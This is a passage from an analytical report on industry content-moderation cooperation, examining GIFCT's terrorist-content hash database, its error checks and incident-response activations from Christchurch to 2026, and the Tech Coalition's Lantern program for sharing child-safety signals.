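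The database is large compared with other lists of terrorist content. Tech Against Terrorism, which maintains a separate hash list, reports that it has hashed 213,512 pieces of content from an archive of 53,990 verified files. It notes that child-abuse databases often contain millions of hashes. It says lists of terrorist content are smaller because groups release material irregularly through channels they control, reviewers often need context to judge it, and institutions have invested in the child-abuse lists for decades.

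### Feedback after the fact

GIFCT doesn't require a second approval before a hash is added, so it relies on members to correct each other later. Since 2019, a member that gets a match has been able to record whether it agrees with the labels and whether the item meets the criteria. Every member with access can see the response and decide whether to keep using the hash.

Only about 2 per cent of hashes had feedback from other members at the end of 2025, the same share as a year earlier, and GIFCT says only that the vast majority of it was positive. For the other 98 per cent, the only assessment in the database is the contributor's. A lack of feedback could mean that other members matched the item and saw no problem, never found a copy, or deleted the copy without looking closely.

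The most detailed figures are from 2022, when members had given feedback on 34,014 hashes, representing about 9,000 distinct items. The feedback supported the listing for 94 per cent of these hashes. For the other 6 per cent, or roughly 2,000 hashes, another member thought the item did not meet the criteria. Support was unanimous for footage from particular attacks. GIFCT also reports the disputed hashes as 0.097 per cent of the whole database, but this would be the error rate only if the roughly two million hashes on which nobody except the contributor had commented were all correct.

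The 6 per cent figure can't be applied to the whole database either, and GIFCT warns against doing so. Members are more likely to comment on a hash when something looks wrong, which would make errors seem more common than they are. But members can comment only on items that turn up on their own services, so they may never see an obscure item that a contributor misjudged. GIFCT adds that many disputes reflect differences between companies' policies.

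In 2022 GIFCT also asked several members to recheck a random sample of the hashes they had contributed. The members found no significant problems, only very few wrong labels and even fewer items that did not belong in the database. Errors were slightly more common among hashes that another member had questioned, which suggests that this feedback does point to real mistakes. But GIFCT did not publish the sample sizes or the number of errors, and each company checked its own hashes.

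### How hashes leave the database

The member that added a hash can remove it, and other members see the change when they next access the database. GIFCT lists four reasons for removal. A member may find in a routine review that an item does not fit the criteria, or it may reassess the item after feedback from another member. Terrorist groups may start or stop using a piece of content, which changes its significance. The member may also no longer have the original file.

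In 2022, a company questioned two hashes that another company had contributed. The contributor found that they belonged to a music video that was not violent, graphic or explicit, and removed them. GIFCT does not say how long the hashes had been in the database or whether any platform had taken the video down because of them. The mistakes that members found in their sample were less obvious. All of that material had some link to terrorism, and GIFCT describes the decisions as finely balanced and requiring deep expertise.

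Missing originals are a harder problem. Companies delete removed content after a set period, partly to comply with privacy law, but GIFCT's general policy is to keep the hash so that members can recognise the file if it returns. After the deletion, the contributor cannot check its own decision, because nobody can reconstruct a film from its hash well enough to judge it. The film can be reviewed again only if someone uploads another copy and a reviewer at some platform watches it. When the company that had listed the music video rechecked its entries, it removed, as a precaution, hashes for which it no longer had records of the original. This protects users from old mistakes but may also let a real propaganda film through. GIFCT does not publish how many hashes members remove or why.

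### The START review

In 2024 GIFCT commissioned a broader examination. Researchers from the National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism (START), a research centre at the University of Maryland, led a working group of member companies and experts from six government and civil society organisations. According to GIFCT's *Year Four Working Groups*, the group was to meet about five times between April and October to look for gaps in the inclusion criteria and suggest extensions. The researchers also examined how members used the database and how well it worked.

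The resulting report, GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review*, recommends ways to make the database more transparent and accurate, which GIFCT committed to carrying out during 2025. The report also covers what keeps members from giving feedback, and GIFCT said it would work on these barriers and look for ways to measure progress. A year later, the share of hashes with feedback was still about 2 per cent. In the hash-sharing chapter of its 2025 report, GIFCT does not list which recommendations it has carried out. It announces another group for 2026, on audio, shared web addresses and the paths users take between platforms.

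Outside researchers led the review, which gave it some independence, but it was not an audit. Its participants could discuss the criteria and the members' experience. To estimate how many of the 408,000 items were wrongly listed, someone would have to check a random sample of the original files, which are spread across the companies that contributed them or no longer exist.

### What happens when experts check each other

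Rottier, van Eeten and Zannettou (2026), in *Gold Standard or Gold-Plated?*, interviewed 14 specialists from seven organisations, including GIFCT, and compared five hash databases. Two of the databases required three reviewers to agree before listing an item. Another varied the number with the difficulty of the case, and one had moved from three reviewers to two after finding that the third added little. The fifth prescribed no review procedure and let members directly add hashes that met the shared criteria. The paper anonymises the databases, but its description of the fifth closely resembles GIFCT.

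The researchers then worked with the Dutch National Police on 2,031 images and videos, each already classified by one police expert. Two other police reviewers, who do this work every day, classified them again as child sexual abuse material, animal pornography or other. They classified the first 1,000 items without seeing any earlier votes. They could see earlier votes for the remaining 1,031, and the researchers alternated which of the two reviewers voted last.

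The two reviewers agreed on 89.4 per cent of files when they worked blind and on 97.1 per cent when they could see earlier votes. Some of this agreement would arise by chance, because most files fell into the same category. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

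Kappa was 0.670 in the blind phase, which implies that the reviewers would have agreed about 68 per cent of the time by chance. They achieved about two thirds of the possible improvement on that rate. Kappa rose to 0.893 when votes were visible. In the blind phase, the reviewers agreed more on videos (0.812) than on images (0.601), probably because videos give more clues.

The higher agreement with visible votes does not show that the decisions were better. Rottier and colleagues warn that reviewers may simply have followed earlier votes, and one reviewer did agree slightly more often when voting third (98.0 per cent) than second (96.2 per cent). The two phases also used different items, which may account for part of the difference.

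For a database with a single check, the most important result is how often both later reviewers rejected the first expert's classification. All three votes could be compared only in the second phase, when at least one person disagreed on 8.4 per cent of files. The two later reviewers, who were as well trained as the first, disagreed with each other on 2.9 per cent. On the other 5.5 per cent, about one file in 18, they both rejected the first expert's classification even though they could see it. This is not an error rate, because the study could judge correctness only by agreement and the police had selected the files for variety.

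The researchers went through 49 disputed items with the two reviewers. The reviewers had disagreed most often because one recognised an image as part of a known series of abuse and the other saw only a single, neutral picture. The second most common reason was estimating a child's age. When in doubt, the reviewers often chose "other", because they would rather miss illegal material than list something lawful. They also mentioned the workload, and one had reviewed 120,000 images the day before.

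Terrorist material can be similarly hard to recognize. A still from an execution film may show only a man talking in a desert, and someone who knows the film will judge it differently from someone who doesn't. The figures for child-abuse material may not apply to terrorist material, because the legal definition of child-abuse material is comparatively firm. Several of the specialists Rottier interviewed thought the checks on terrorist content were looser, though half of the 14 knew little about how those checks worked.

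The experiment is also a reason to be cautious about GIFCT's feedback figures. A reviewer at platform B who gets a match knows that another company has already listed the file and can see its label. This resembles the phase of the experiment with visible votes, where people agreed more readily. The 94 per cent support in 2022 may therefore partly reflect deference to the first company.

Rottier and colleagues recommend two reviewers for clear cases, a third when a reviewer flags an item as uncertain, and three blind votes for evidence in criminal cases. The interviewees were evenly split between two reviewers and three. Every extra check takes time and exposes another person to disturbing material, and one specialist called routine triple checking "a massive waste of time".

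Members of a consortium share hashes so that they don't have to send each other the files, so a second company cannot judge an item before it enters the database. A police force does not have this difficulty. GIFCT could ask the contributing company to have two of its own reviewers classify borderline items separately. That would catch slips and missed context, but both reviewers would apply the same company's idea of what glorifies terrorism.

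## Emergency response from Christchurch to 2026

A second reviewer adds minutes or hours to a decision. That delay matters far more while a gunman is livestreaming a murder than it does for a propaganda film that has circulated for years. The footage's hash is not yet on the shared list, so each platform depends on its own users, moderators and software to notice it, and viewers may already be saving copies. GIFCT's emergency procedure, the Incident Response Framework, dates from the livestreamed attack on two mosques in Christchurch in March 2019.

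### Christchurch, 15 March 2019

The gunman killed 51 people and broadcast the attack on Facebook Live. Most of what outsiders know about Facebook's response comes from *Update on New Zealand*, by Chris Sonderby, then the company's deputy general counsel, and *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, by Guy Rosen, who ran product management. The timeline below uses their figures.

| Time | What happened |
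|---|---|
| Start | The gunman begins to broadcast |
| 17 minutes | The broadcast ends, with fewer than 200 views and no user reports |
| Before Facebook knows of the video | A user of the message board 8chan posts a link to a copy on a file-sharing site |
| 29 minutes | A user reports the video to Facebook for the first time |
| Time not published | New Zealand Police contact Facebook, which removes the video within minutes, after about 4,000 views |
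| First 24 hours | Facebook blocks more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removes about 300,000 others after users have posted them |

About 95 per cent of the views of the original video therefore came after the broadcast had ended. Facebook could have prevented many of them by reacting sooner, even if it had missed the broadcast. But it could not remove the copy already on the file-sharing site, and Rosen believed that the wider circulation started there.

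Rosen gave two reasons why Facebook didn't notice the video sooner. First, its software learned to detect violence from thousands of examples, and there were few videos like this one to learn from. Software that flagged anything similar might also have flagged thousands of broadcasts of shooting games, and reviewers could have missed the real attack among them. Second, Facebook gave priority to reports about live videos, but to reports about recently ended videos only if the user reported a suicide. The first person to report the Christchurch video chose a different category, so the report went through a slower procedure.

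According to Sonderby, Facebook hashed the original video and automatically removed anything that looked similar. GIFCT, by contrast, usually says that a person reviews each match before a platform acts. Facebook had banned the footage even in news reports and in posts that condemned the attack, so reviewing the context would not have changed the decision. A reviewer could still have caught a false match, but Facebook evidently accepted that risk at that volume.

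Matching the original video was not enough to catch every copy. Some people repeatedly edited and re-uploaded it to evade detection. Many more changed it unintentionally by filming a television or recording their screens, and some television channels broadcast parts of it. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions. It began matching the soundtrack as well, which can identify a copy whose picture has changed too much for perceptual hashing.

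Facebook shared more than 800 distinct videos with other companies through the GIFCT database, along with web addresses and an explanation of its enforcement decisions. The consortium could therefore pass on many variants before it had a formal emergency procedure. Sonderby did not publish how soon the first hash reached the database or how many copies other companies caught with it.

### What the 80 per cent covers

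Facebook's figures imply that it blocked four in five of the copies it found:

1.2 million / (1.2 million + 0.3 million) = 80 per cent

Sonderby's post makes clear that the 1.5 million removals include the 1.2 million blocked uploads. *The Buffalo Attack* (2022), a report by the British communications regulator Ofcom, counts the 1.2 million as additional.

The calculation excludes every copy that Facebook never found. If there were 100,000 of those, the true block rate was 75 per cent, and if there were 500,000, it was 60 per cent. Both counts of missed copies are hypothetical, and nobody has published an estimate of the real one. Repeated attempts also make the number of blocked copies larger than the number of people blocked, because someone who tries and fails to upload the same file ten times adds ten to the count.

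Copies also vary widely in how many people see them. If one of the 300,000 stayed up for six hours on a popular page, it may have reached more people than thousands of the others combined. Just Security's *Sizing Up Facebook's New Disclosures About the Christchurch Shooting* asked for the two numbers that would settle how widely the copies were seen: how many users engaged with them and how long they stayed online on average. Facebook's two posts include neither number.

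The 80 per cent figure also applies only to Facebook. Just Security inferred from Facebook's account that people took the video from Facebook to sites such as YouTube, altered it, and uploaded it to Facebook again. A high block rate on one platform is less useful if people can collect new versions from another. A consortium might help with this spread between platforms, which no published figure measures.

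Facebook's block rate was also probably much lower than the daily average in the first hours, when it had few or no variants to match against. The 1.5 million copies amount to an average of 62,500 an hour. At that rate, a platform of Facebook's size that received a usable hash one hour earlier could have checked about 60,000 more uploads against it, though the real number would depend on when the uploads peaked.

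Just Security also distinguished stopping a live broadcast from stopping copies of the recording, two problems that the public debate had conflated. Shared hashes help only with recordings. A live broadcast is new, so a platform needs its own detection or a quick report from a viewer. One proposal was to delay all live video by some seconds or minutes, as television stations sometimes do. Rosen replied that a delay would not solve the problem, given millions of broadcasts a day, and would slow the user reports Facebook relied on. Just Security added that authoritarian governments might demand that companies use the delay to silence dissidents.

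### From one protocol to three types of activation

GIFCT modelled its first emergency procedure, the Content Incident Protocol, on what its members had done after Christchurch. According to GIFCT's *The Incident Response Framework*, it later added two more types of activation, Content Incident and Incident. In GIFCT's list of past attacks, every Content Incident Protocol activation followed a livestream, and both Content Incidents followed recordings that the attackers released. GIFCT used Incident for attacks that had an important online component but did not lead to hash-sharing.

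In 2024 a GIFCT working group reviewed these categories. According to GIFCT, many participants were concerned about AI-generated content appearing around attacks. They also discussed the growing number of attackers who radicalise themselves or belong to loose movements instead of established groups. GIFCT (2025) announced the revised framework on 24 September 2025, with three new types that it does not rank by severity.

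| Activation | When GIFCT uses it |
|---|---|
| Perpetrator Content Incident | Footage or other material that the attacker produced is circulating online |
| Digital Footprint Incident | The attacker had a significant online presence but made no media as part of the attack |
| Incident Advisory | Information is very unclear, or the event has no obvious end |

The revision removed the distinction between livestreams and recordings, which makes sense because a platform that receives a copy faces the same task either way. GIFCT can also begin with an Incident Advisory and change to another type when it learns more. Without that option, staff would have to either wait for certainty or declare something they might need to withdraw.

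Only the Perpetrator Content Incident opens the database to hashes of an attack. The footage may include a livestream of murder or attempted murder by the attacker or an accomplice. For this type of activation, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. GIFCT and its members exchange information about the violence while they work out whether it meets the criteria.
2. GIFCT's Operating Board formally decides to activate, with the executive director taking part as needed.
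3. GIFCT alerts all members, the government of the affected country and its own Independent Advisory Committee.
4. Members add hashes of the attacker's videos and images to the database and share other relevant information through internal channels. Each member searches its own service and applies its own rules.
5. GIFCT closes the activation and then holds a debriefing with members, governments and civil society groups.

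Most incidents don't get past the first step, information sharing. By GIFCT's count, members shared information about 113 violent incidents in 2025, and GIFCT activated the framework for 14 of them. An alert that doesn't lead to an activation can still help, because a moderator who knows an attack is under way may recognise a clip that would otherwise look like a scene from a video game.

Companies make the decision through the board. They know their own systems and can probably tell quickly whether footage is spreading. They may also have to decide whether to declare an emergency that started on a board member's own service, since attackers have broadcast on both Facebook and Twitch. GIFCT's description of this step doesn't give a deadline or the number of votes required.

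GIFCT decides when to close an activation based on how much time has passed since the violence ended and on members' reports of attempts to upload new versions. The footage may still be circulating after an activation closes. Members can still add hashes, and the existing hashes stay in the database.

### Halle and Buffalo

GIFCT first used the new protocol on 9 October 2019, when a gunman attacked a synagogue and a kebab shop in the German city of Halle and broadcast the attack on Twitch. Twitch removed the video after 2,200 people had viewed it, according to a New York Times headline that Ofcom cites. GIFCT's lists give only the date of the activation, so the delay between the attack and the activation could have been anything from minutes to most of a day.

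On 14 May 2022, a gunman killed ten people and injured three at a supermarket in a mostly Black neighbourhood of Buffalo. GIFCT again activated the protocol that day, and its list again doesn't give the hour. But Ofcom investigated how the footage spread, which makes this the best-documented case after Christchurch.

The Buffalo attacker modelled his plan on the Christchurch attack and copied large parts of that gunman's manifesto. His diary shows that he considered streaming on Facebook but preferred Twitch, partly because people could watch without an account. About 30 minutes before the attack, he invited people to a private Discord server that held the diary, and 15 of them followed the link.

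He was on air for just under 25 minutes, but the shooting began only near the end, and Twitch cut the stream less than two minutes later. At most 28 people watched any part of the broadcast. The response was much faster than at Christchurch, where Facebook received its first user report 12 minutes after the broadcast had ended.

Millions of people saw the footage, although the live audience stayed below 30. Ofcom thinks one of those viewers probably recorded the stream and passed it on, though this is unproven. Copies or links then appeared on Twitter, Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Telegram, TikTok, BitChute and Streamable. Because a single recording was enough to spread the footage, limiting the live audience could not by itself keep the later audience small.

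Two things limited what GIFCT could do. TikTok and Streamable were not yet members, so its hashes did not help them. And Facebook told Ofcom that its users had mostly shared links to copies on other sites, not the footage itself. Hashing uploaded files does not detect such links. Either the company hosting the video has to remove it, or the platform where the link was posted needs to know the video's web address.

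Ofcom compared Buffalo with a series of shootings in Memphis that September, which the attacker partly broadcast on Facebook Live. GIFCT activated the same protocol for both, yet the Buffalo footage spread much more widely. Ofcom concluded that the industry's response seemed to have had very little influence on how far the footage spread. It thought ideology mattered more, because a small group of committed supporters had promoted the Buffalo video, whereas the Memphis attacker did not appear to have a political motive.

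This finding is weaker than it sounds, because the response may have reduced the spread in both cases even though something else must explain why the outcomes were so different. Testing this would require an estimate of how far the Buffalo footage would have travelled without shared hashes. Ofcom also says elsewhere in its report that GIFCT and similar initiatives have had a notable impact on the spread of attack footage since Christchurch, but it does not quantify either judgement.

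### Zagreb and the autumn of 2026

By 2026 GIFCT was publishing when it opened and closed each activation for attackers' footage. *Incident Response* (2026), its notice about an attack in Zagreb, Croatia, lists an activation from 2:04 p.m. US Eastern time on 14 September to 12:46 p.m. the next day. In those 22 hours and 42 minutes, members added about three visually distinct items to the database.

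The notice doesn't identify the attack. The most likely candidate is a stabbing at a Zagreb high school three days earlier, on Friday 11 September, in which a student wounded another student and a janitor, according to the Associated Press story *High school stabbing in Croatia leaves 2 wounded and attacker detained* (2026). The story appeared at 10:45 a.m. on the Friday, and GIFCT activated its procedure at 8:04 p.m. on the Monday, both Zagreb time. If this was the attack, the delay was more than 81 hours.

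That would be far longer than in Halle or Buffalo, but GIFCT was not necessarily slow. The attacker's footage may have surfaced only after the weekend, or evidence of an extremist motive may have taken days to emerge. The first news reports mentioned a falling-out between students. On the first day, the UN children's agency, UNICEF, appealed to the public not to share photographs or videos of the attack, according to Večernji.hr's *Apel UNICEF-a nakon napada u Zagrebu*. But those could have been recordings by bystanders, which GIFCT's criteria have excluded.

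| Attack | Live audience | Delay from attack to activation | Later entries in the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christchurch, 2019 | Fewer than 200 views | No procedure existed; GIFCT dates the first separate label to the same day | 90,772 hashes |
| Halle, 2019 | Not known | Same day, hour not published | 32,258 hashes |
| Buffalo, 2022 | 28 people or fewer | Same day, hour not published | 46,280 hashes |
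| Zagreb, 2026 | Not known | Over 81 hours, if the attack was the school stabbing | About 3 distinct items |

The last column mixes two units, because GIFCT counts hashes in its annual reports and distinct items in its notices. Each of the three Zagreb items may have many hashes. The hash counts for the older attacks also include years of additions up to the end of 2025, whereas the Zagreb figure covers less than a day.

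GIFCT published the same kind of notice for other attacks that autumn. According to these notices, members added about three items after an attack in Banga, in the Philippines, where the activation stayed open over a weekend. They added about 42 after an attack in Rome and about four after one in Umhlali, South Africa. After a later attack in Kuching, Malaysia, they added about 826, according to GIFCT's notice of October 2026.

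| Place | Opened (2026) | Time open | Distinct items added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zagreb | 14 September | 22 h 42 min | 3 |
| Banga | 18 September | 71 h 32 min | 3 |
| Rome | 21 September | 23 h 8 min | 42 |
| Umhlali | 13 October | 25 h 30 min | 4 |
| Kuching | 21 October | 31 h 8 min | 826 |

The Kuching activation produced about 27 new items an hour, and roughly as many in total as the 800 versions of the Christchurch video. This is a loose comparison, since the Christchurch figure covers only videos and the Kuching figure may include many still images. GIFCT followed the same steps in all five cases, but the number of items differed by a factor of more than 250. The length of the activation explains little of this difference, since Banga was open for more than twice as long as Kuching.

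A low number could mean that few versions existed, that members removed the first copies before anyone could alter them, or that members found more versions without sharing them. The notices do not include the number of copies members removed, which would help to distinguish these explanations. They also do not give the time of the attack, so anyone calculating the delay has to identify the attack from news reports and might pick the wrong one.

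GIFCT informed the public quickly once it had decided to activate. It published the first version of each notice 19 to 36 minutes after activation, according to the times listed in the notices.

### The record of activations

GIFCT had activated the framework 35 times by the end of 2025, including 14 times that year. GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity*, a running list, shows 28 more activations in 2026 up to 10 November, for a total of 63. The table counts activations by year, using GIFCT's latest list. The last column covers those that allowed members to share hashes of the attacker's footage.

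| Year | All activations | With hash-sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2 | 2 |
| 2020 | 1 | 1 |
| 2021 | 3 | 0 |
| 2022 | 7 | 3 |
| 2023 | 3 | 1 |
| 2024 | 5 | 4 |
| 2025 | 14 | 2 |
| 2026, to 10 November | 28 | 10 |

GIFCT confirmed in November that activations had reached a record in 2026. Part of the increase may come from the broader 2025 categories, which cover cases where an attacker left only a trail of posts or where nobody yet knows what happened. Those categories cannot easily explain the rise in activations for attackers' footage (last column), because the old framework already covered both livestreams and recordings. There were ten such activations in 2026, compared with 13 in the previous seven years combined. Six of the ten fell between 14 September and 21 October.

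Attacks may have become more frequent. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *How the true crime community is fueling a global school violence crisis* describes a surge of school attacks in 15 countries that autumn and links it to an online subculture of people fascinated by killers. GIFCT may also have become readier to activate, since its membership has grown and more people might spot footage and ask for help.

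GIFCT's figures for 2024 are inconsistent. Its report for that year counts seven activations, including Incidents for Mumbai in February and Aleppo in December. The list in its next report omits those two, leaving five. In a letter in the 2024 report, the board's chair mentions formal responses to four events, presumably the four that involved hash-sharing.

GIFCT's earlier report nevertheless gives a total of 21 activations from 2019 to the end of 2024, and its later report lists 21. The later list includes Christchurch as a prototype. The earlier breakdown has one fewer Content Incident Protocol, so it probably leaves Christchurch out. This does not fully reconcile the two reports, because removing Christchurch from the later list and adding Mumbai and Aleppo gives 22. GIFCT does not explain the change. Activations either doubled or nearly tripled in 2025, depending on which report is right.

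GIFCT's list of activations also contains a smaller error. It gives the date for a livestreamed stabbing in the Turkish city of Eskişehir as 21 August 2024, but the same annual report gives it elsewhere as 12 August. Anyone using the list to measure response times would conclude that GIFCT took nine days to respond.

### Hashes per attack

Thirteen attacks had their own label in the database at the end of 2025. Together they accounted for about 303,000 hashes.

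| Attack | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Udaipur, India, 2022 | 119,764 |
| Christchurch, New Zealand, 2019 | 90,772 |
| Buffalo, US, 2022 | 46,280 |
| Halle, Germany, 2019 | 32,258 |
| Odintsovo, Russia, 2025 | 6,652 |
| Memphis, US, 2022 | 3,703 |
| Eskişehir, Türkiye, 2024 | 1,378 |
| Volgograd, Russia, 2024 | 840 |
| Levittown, US, 2024 | 757 |
| Glendale, US, 2020 | 572 |
| Pirkkala, Finland, 2025 | 99 |
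| Perry, US, 2024 | 41 |
| Louisville, US, 2023 | 3 |

Four attacks account for 95 per cent of these hashes. The attack in Udaipur produced the most. The attackers killed one man and released a video of it afterwards, rather than livestreaming it. A consortium that had prepared only for livestreams would have missed this case.

The number of hashes for each video depends on how many versions people made, how many members hashed them, how many algorithms those members used and whether a company added a hash for every copy it removed, so the table does not rank the videos by how far they spread. Christchurch has over a hundred hashes for each of the 800 versions that Facebook counted in 2019, compared with about six per item in the database as a whole. Members have probably found more versions since, but some of the difference must come from how they hash. GIFCT does not say why Udaipur has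 more hashes than Christchurch.

The gap between Buffalo and Memphis does fit Ofcom's account. Buffalo has more than 12 times as many hashes, and Ofcom had other evidence that the Buffalo footage spread further. The three hashes for Louisville, where a gunman livestreamed an attack on a bank, could mean either that the platform removed the video before others could copy it or that copies circulated that no member added.

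Members seem to add few hashes for old attacks. Each attack's share of the labelled hashes, which GIFCT published a year earlier, implies that the counts for the 11 attacks before 2025 rose by no more than a few hundred during that year. Either people mostly repost versions that the database already covers, or members have stopped adding new ones.

### Detection, decision and distribution

Three delays separate an attack from the moment another platform can recognise the footage. The detection delay lasts until someone at a company realises what the footage is. The decision delay lasts until the company is allowed to list it, which in GIFCT's system requires an activation. The distribution delay is the time taken to add the hash, send it to other members and load it into their software.

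Suppose an attacker starts a broadcast at noon. Platform A finds it at 12:20, GIFCT activates at 1:30, and platform A adds a hash at 1:35. Platform B updates its copy of the list once an hour, so it has the hash by 2:35 at the latest. Without the consortium, platform B would have learned of the video from a user report at 4:00, at least 85 minutes later.

Platform A gains nothing from its own hash being in the shared database, because it had already found the video. If its software had detected the broadcast after two minutes instead of 20, platform B would still have received the hash at 2:35, because GIFCT would still have activated at 1:30. If GIFCT had activated at 12:30, platform B would have had the hash an hour sooner. If the number of copies doubled every 20 minutes, there would be eight times as many after an hour.

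The consortium speeds up distribution. After Christchurch, Facebook could send hashes for hundreds of versions of the video to many companies through one channel instead of contacting each company separately. How long this takes is unknown, because GIFCT does not publish the time between an activation and the first hash or how often members update their lists.

Shared hashes come too late to help the platform where the attacker broadcasts detect the attack. GIFCT's early warnings could help that platform, but only if someone else notices the violence first, and there may be little time for that. In the Buffalo attack, Twitch ended the stream within two minutes of the first shot. Every other member can use the shared hash to detect copies without having to find one itself first.

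GIFCT's procedure can delay the decision to list footage. A company can remove footage from its own service at any time, and must meet any deadline the law sets, but it cannot list the footage under GIFCT's rules until the board has agreed. Without a vote, a member might hastily add many hashes of footage from an event that turned out to be a film shoot or an ordinary crime, and other members would then match news reports and witnesses' posts against them. The delay matters most in the first hours, when the fewest versions exist and a hash covers the largest share of them.

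Companies could reduce that drawback without abandoning the vote. A member could add provisional hashes as soon as it found the footage, and other members could use them only to send matches to a reviewer. The board's decision would then confirm or delete the hashes. This would extend an existing practice, since members already exchange information before an activation, but reviewers would have to handle more false alarms.

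Outsiders cannot tell how much time such a change would save. GIFCT (2023), a handbook by a working group of companies, governments and civil society representatives, suggests what to measure during an incident for transparency reports. Its measures include the time taken to activate the framework, the time platforms take to act on content and the number of false positives. None of these appears in the incident-response chapters of GIFCT's reports for 2024 and 2025. The 2026 notices give the hour of activation, but not the starting time needed to calculate how long activation took.

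Faster hashes would help with only a minority of activations. In 12 of the 14 activations in 2025, and 18 of the 28 on the 2026 list, GIFCT did not open the database to footage from the attack. Members instead shared open-source findings, briefings and information about the attacker's online presence, none of which could be matched to uploads by hash.

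## Programs that share accounts, links and behaviour as well as files

GIFCT's members can tell each other which accounts an attacker used even when no footage of the attack is circulating. Companies trying to protect children need this kind of information all the time, because much abuse reaches them as conversations, accounts and links. Suppose a man befriends a girl in a game's public chat and persuades her to continue on a messaging app. He then asks for intimate photographs there and threatens to publish them unless she sends money through a payment service. The photographs are new, so their hashes aren't on any list. The game company has a record only of a friendly chat that stopped, and the payment company only of a small transfer, so neither has much reason to investigate.

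The Tech Coalition, an alliance of 60 technology companies, set up Lantern to let companies connect such records. The coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2023* cites a study by Thorn, a child-safety organisation, in which two thirds of the minors said that someone they met online had asked them to move from a public forum to a private conversation on another platform. Many of those requests were probably innocent, so a request to move is weak evidence unless a company knows more about the person who made it.

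Links create a similar gap. When an offender posts only a web address on a social network, the network has no file to hash, and the host that stores the file doesn't know who is advertising the link. During Lantern's two-year pilot, the file host MEGA gave Meta a set of addresses that led to confirmed abuse material. Meta looked for related activity on its own services and removed more than 10,000 Facebook profiles, Pages and Instagram accounts.

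### Who can join Lantern

Lantern launched in August 2023. It is free, and open to technology companies and financial institutions but not to governments, police, researchers or charities. It had 31 participants at the end of 2025 and 35 in 2026, according to the Tech Coalition's *Advancing child safety through signal sharing*. TikTok announced a partnership with Lantern in September 2026 (Hutchinson, 2026, *TikTok commits to expanded child protection initiatives*).

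An applicant must ban child exploitation in its published rules and explain in its privacy policy when it shares information for safety reasons. It needs staff who can investigate signals by hand, an appeals process for users, and a way to report illegal material to the authorities. It then signs a legal agreement with the other participants.

Financial institutions in Lantern can receive signals but not contribute them. In the pilot that began in 2024, they used a separate database, and technology companies added a signal only after confirming a financial element such as a payment. The six companies in the pilot shared 1,935 signals, which supported 108 investigations, according to the Tech Coalition's *Annual transparency report 2025*. Only US institutions could participate until 2026, when the Tech Coalition announced in *Lantern expands to financial institutions worldwide* that firms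 from any country could apply.

### What a signal contains

A Lantern signal can be a hash, a web address, a keyword, a prompt for an AI image generator or information about an account, such as a username or email address. The company that uploads a signal must add at least one tag from a shared list, such as the tag for an adult who introduces sexual content into conversations with a child. The company also records how severe the violation is and whether its staff have reviewed it. It can also name other platforms that the offender seems to use.

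The Tech Coalition also describes behaviour, such as repeated unwanted contact with minors, as a type of signal. But companies upload such incidents as account data, according to the coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*. The recipient gets a username and a tag describing what the account's owner did, not a pattern that software could search for.

| Signals shared | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
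| Web addresses | 141,923 | 574,702 |
| Hashes | 101,285 | 369,230 |
| Keywords and AI prompts | 367 | 32,729 |
| Account information | 52,761 | 6,941 |
| Total | 296,336 | 983,602 |

The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* shows that account information, which hash lists lack, fell by 87 per cent in 2025 and made up less than 1 per cent of that year's signals. By volume, Lantern is mainly a list of links and files. Volume understates the value of account signals, since one username can lead investigators to a whole group of offenders, but the Tech Coalition still treats the decline as a problem. It wants companies to share several details about each offender, so that recipients have more chances of finding a match.

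### What the recipient must do

The Tech Coalition stresses that signals "are not decisions or conclusions". A company must review a violation manually before sharing a signal. The recipient then searches its own service for related activity and can act only if it finds a breach of its own rules. Lantern has no function for automatic enforcement.

This second investigation is necessary because two people on different services can have the same username. In a 2024 trial, one platform noticed that offenders were posting abuse material and telling viewers to contact particular usernames on another platform for more. It passed the names to that platform, which investigated them and took action against 73.5 per cent. These were unusually strong leads, because the offenders had advertised the accounts themselves, but more than a quarter still led to no action. The Tech Coalition doesn't explain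 why. Some accounts may have been inactive, and others may have belonged to someone else, who would have been wrongly banned if the platform had banned every name on the list.

Most participants handle signals by hand. Lantern runs on ThreatExchange, a data-sharing system that Meta built and provides for free. In 2025, five companies connected their own software to it, 22 looked up signals through its web interface, and four had not finished setting up access. A million links and hashes are too many to check through a web page, so many signals probably go unused. One of the Tech Coalition's aims for 2026 is to help companies process them in bulk.

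Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), the consultancy that also assessed GIFCT, examined Lantern before its launch. BSR's *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment* warns that signals lose context when they move between companies. For example, one company might upload every conversation containing a certain keyword, and the recipients could not tell what the speakers meant. BSR thought the risk was greater for grooming and sextortion than for abuse images, which have clearer definitions. It also thought that gay and transgender people, sex workers and speakers of less common languages were more likely to face false accusations.

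If several companies act on the same mistaken signal, a person can lose access to several services at once. The duty to investigate is supposed to prevent this, but BSR expected it to be hard to enforce. BSR also reported that companies might act on signals automatically because they feared legal trouble for ignoring one, and that some legal teams advised against joining at all.

Even one mistaken ban can do serious harm. Boston 25 News' *‘More than devastating’: Locked out Meta users accused of ‘vicious’ act* reports that thousands of Facebook and Instagram users believe Meta's AI falsely accused them of child exploitation. They include a great-grandmother in Massachusetts whose Facebook account Meta disabled. The story doesn't connect these bans to Lantern, but a false signal about an account could get the user banned from every service that relied on that signal.

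### Privacy rules and audits

Participants can share a signal only if the law and their own privacy policies allow it and sharing is necessary and proportionate. In 2023 the rules excluded passport and social security numbers, details of work or education, and sensitive personal characteristics. They also excluded all information about children and teenagers except hashes of abuse material.

The Tech Coalition has since relaxed the rule on minors, on the grounds that companies increasingly find that the main offender is under 18. Since 2025, companies have been able to share information about such offenders if they take extra care to verify the case, add a special tag and send the signal only to the company directly concerned. Two of the four case studies in the 2025 report involve suspects aged 13 and 17. BSR had advised against sharing data about minors unless evidence showed that it was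 necessary. More frequent detection shows a need for some response, but not that sharing the data works.

Lantern also sets time limits for keeping signals. In 2025, participants deleted 44,210 signals that had reached their limit or no longer met the rules. Only the company that uploaded a signal can delete it. If that company reverses a ban on appeal, it should withdraw the signal, but doing so does not by itself restore accounts that other companies have closed.

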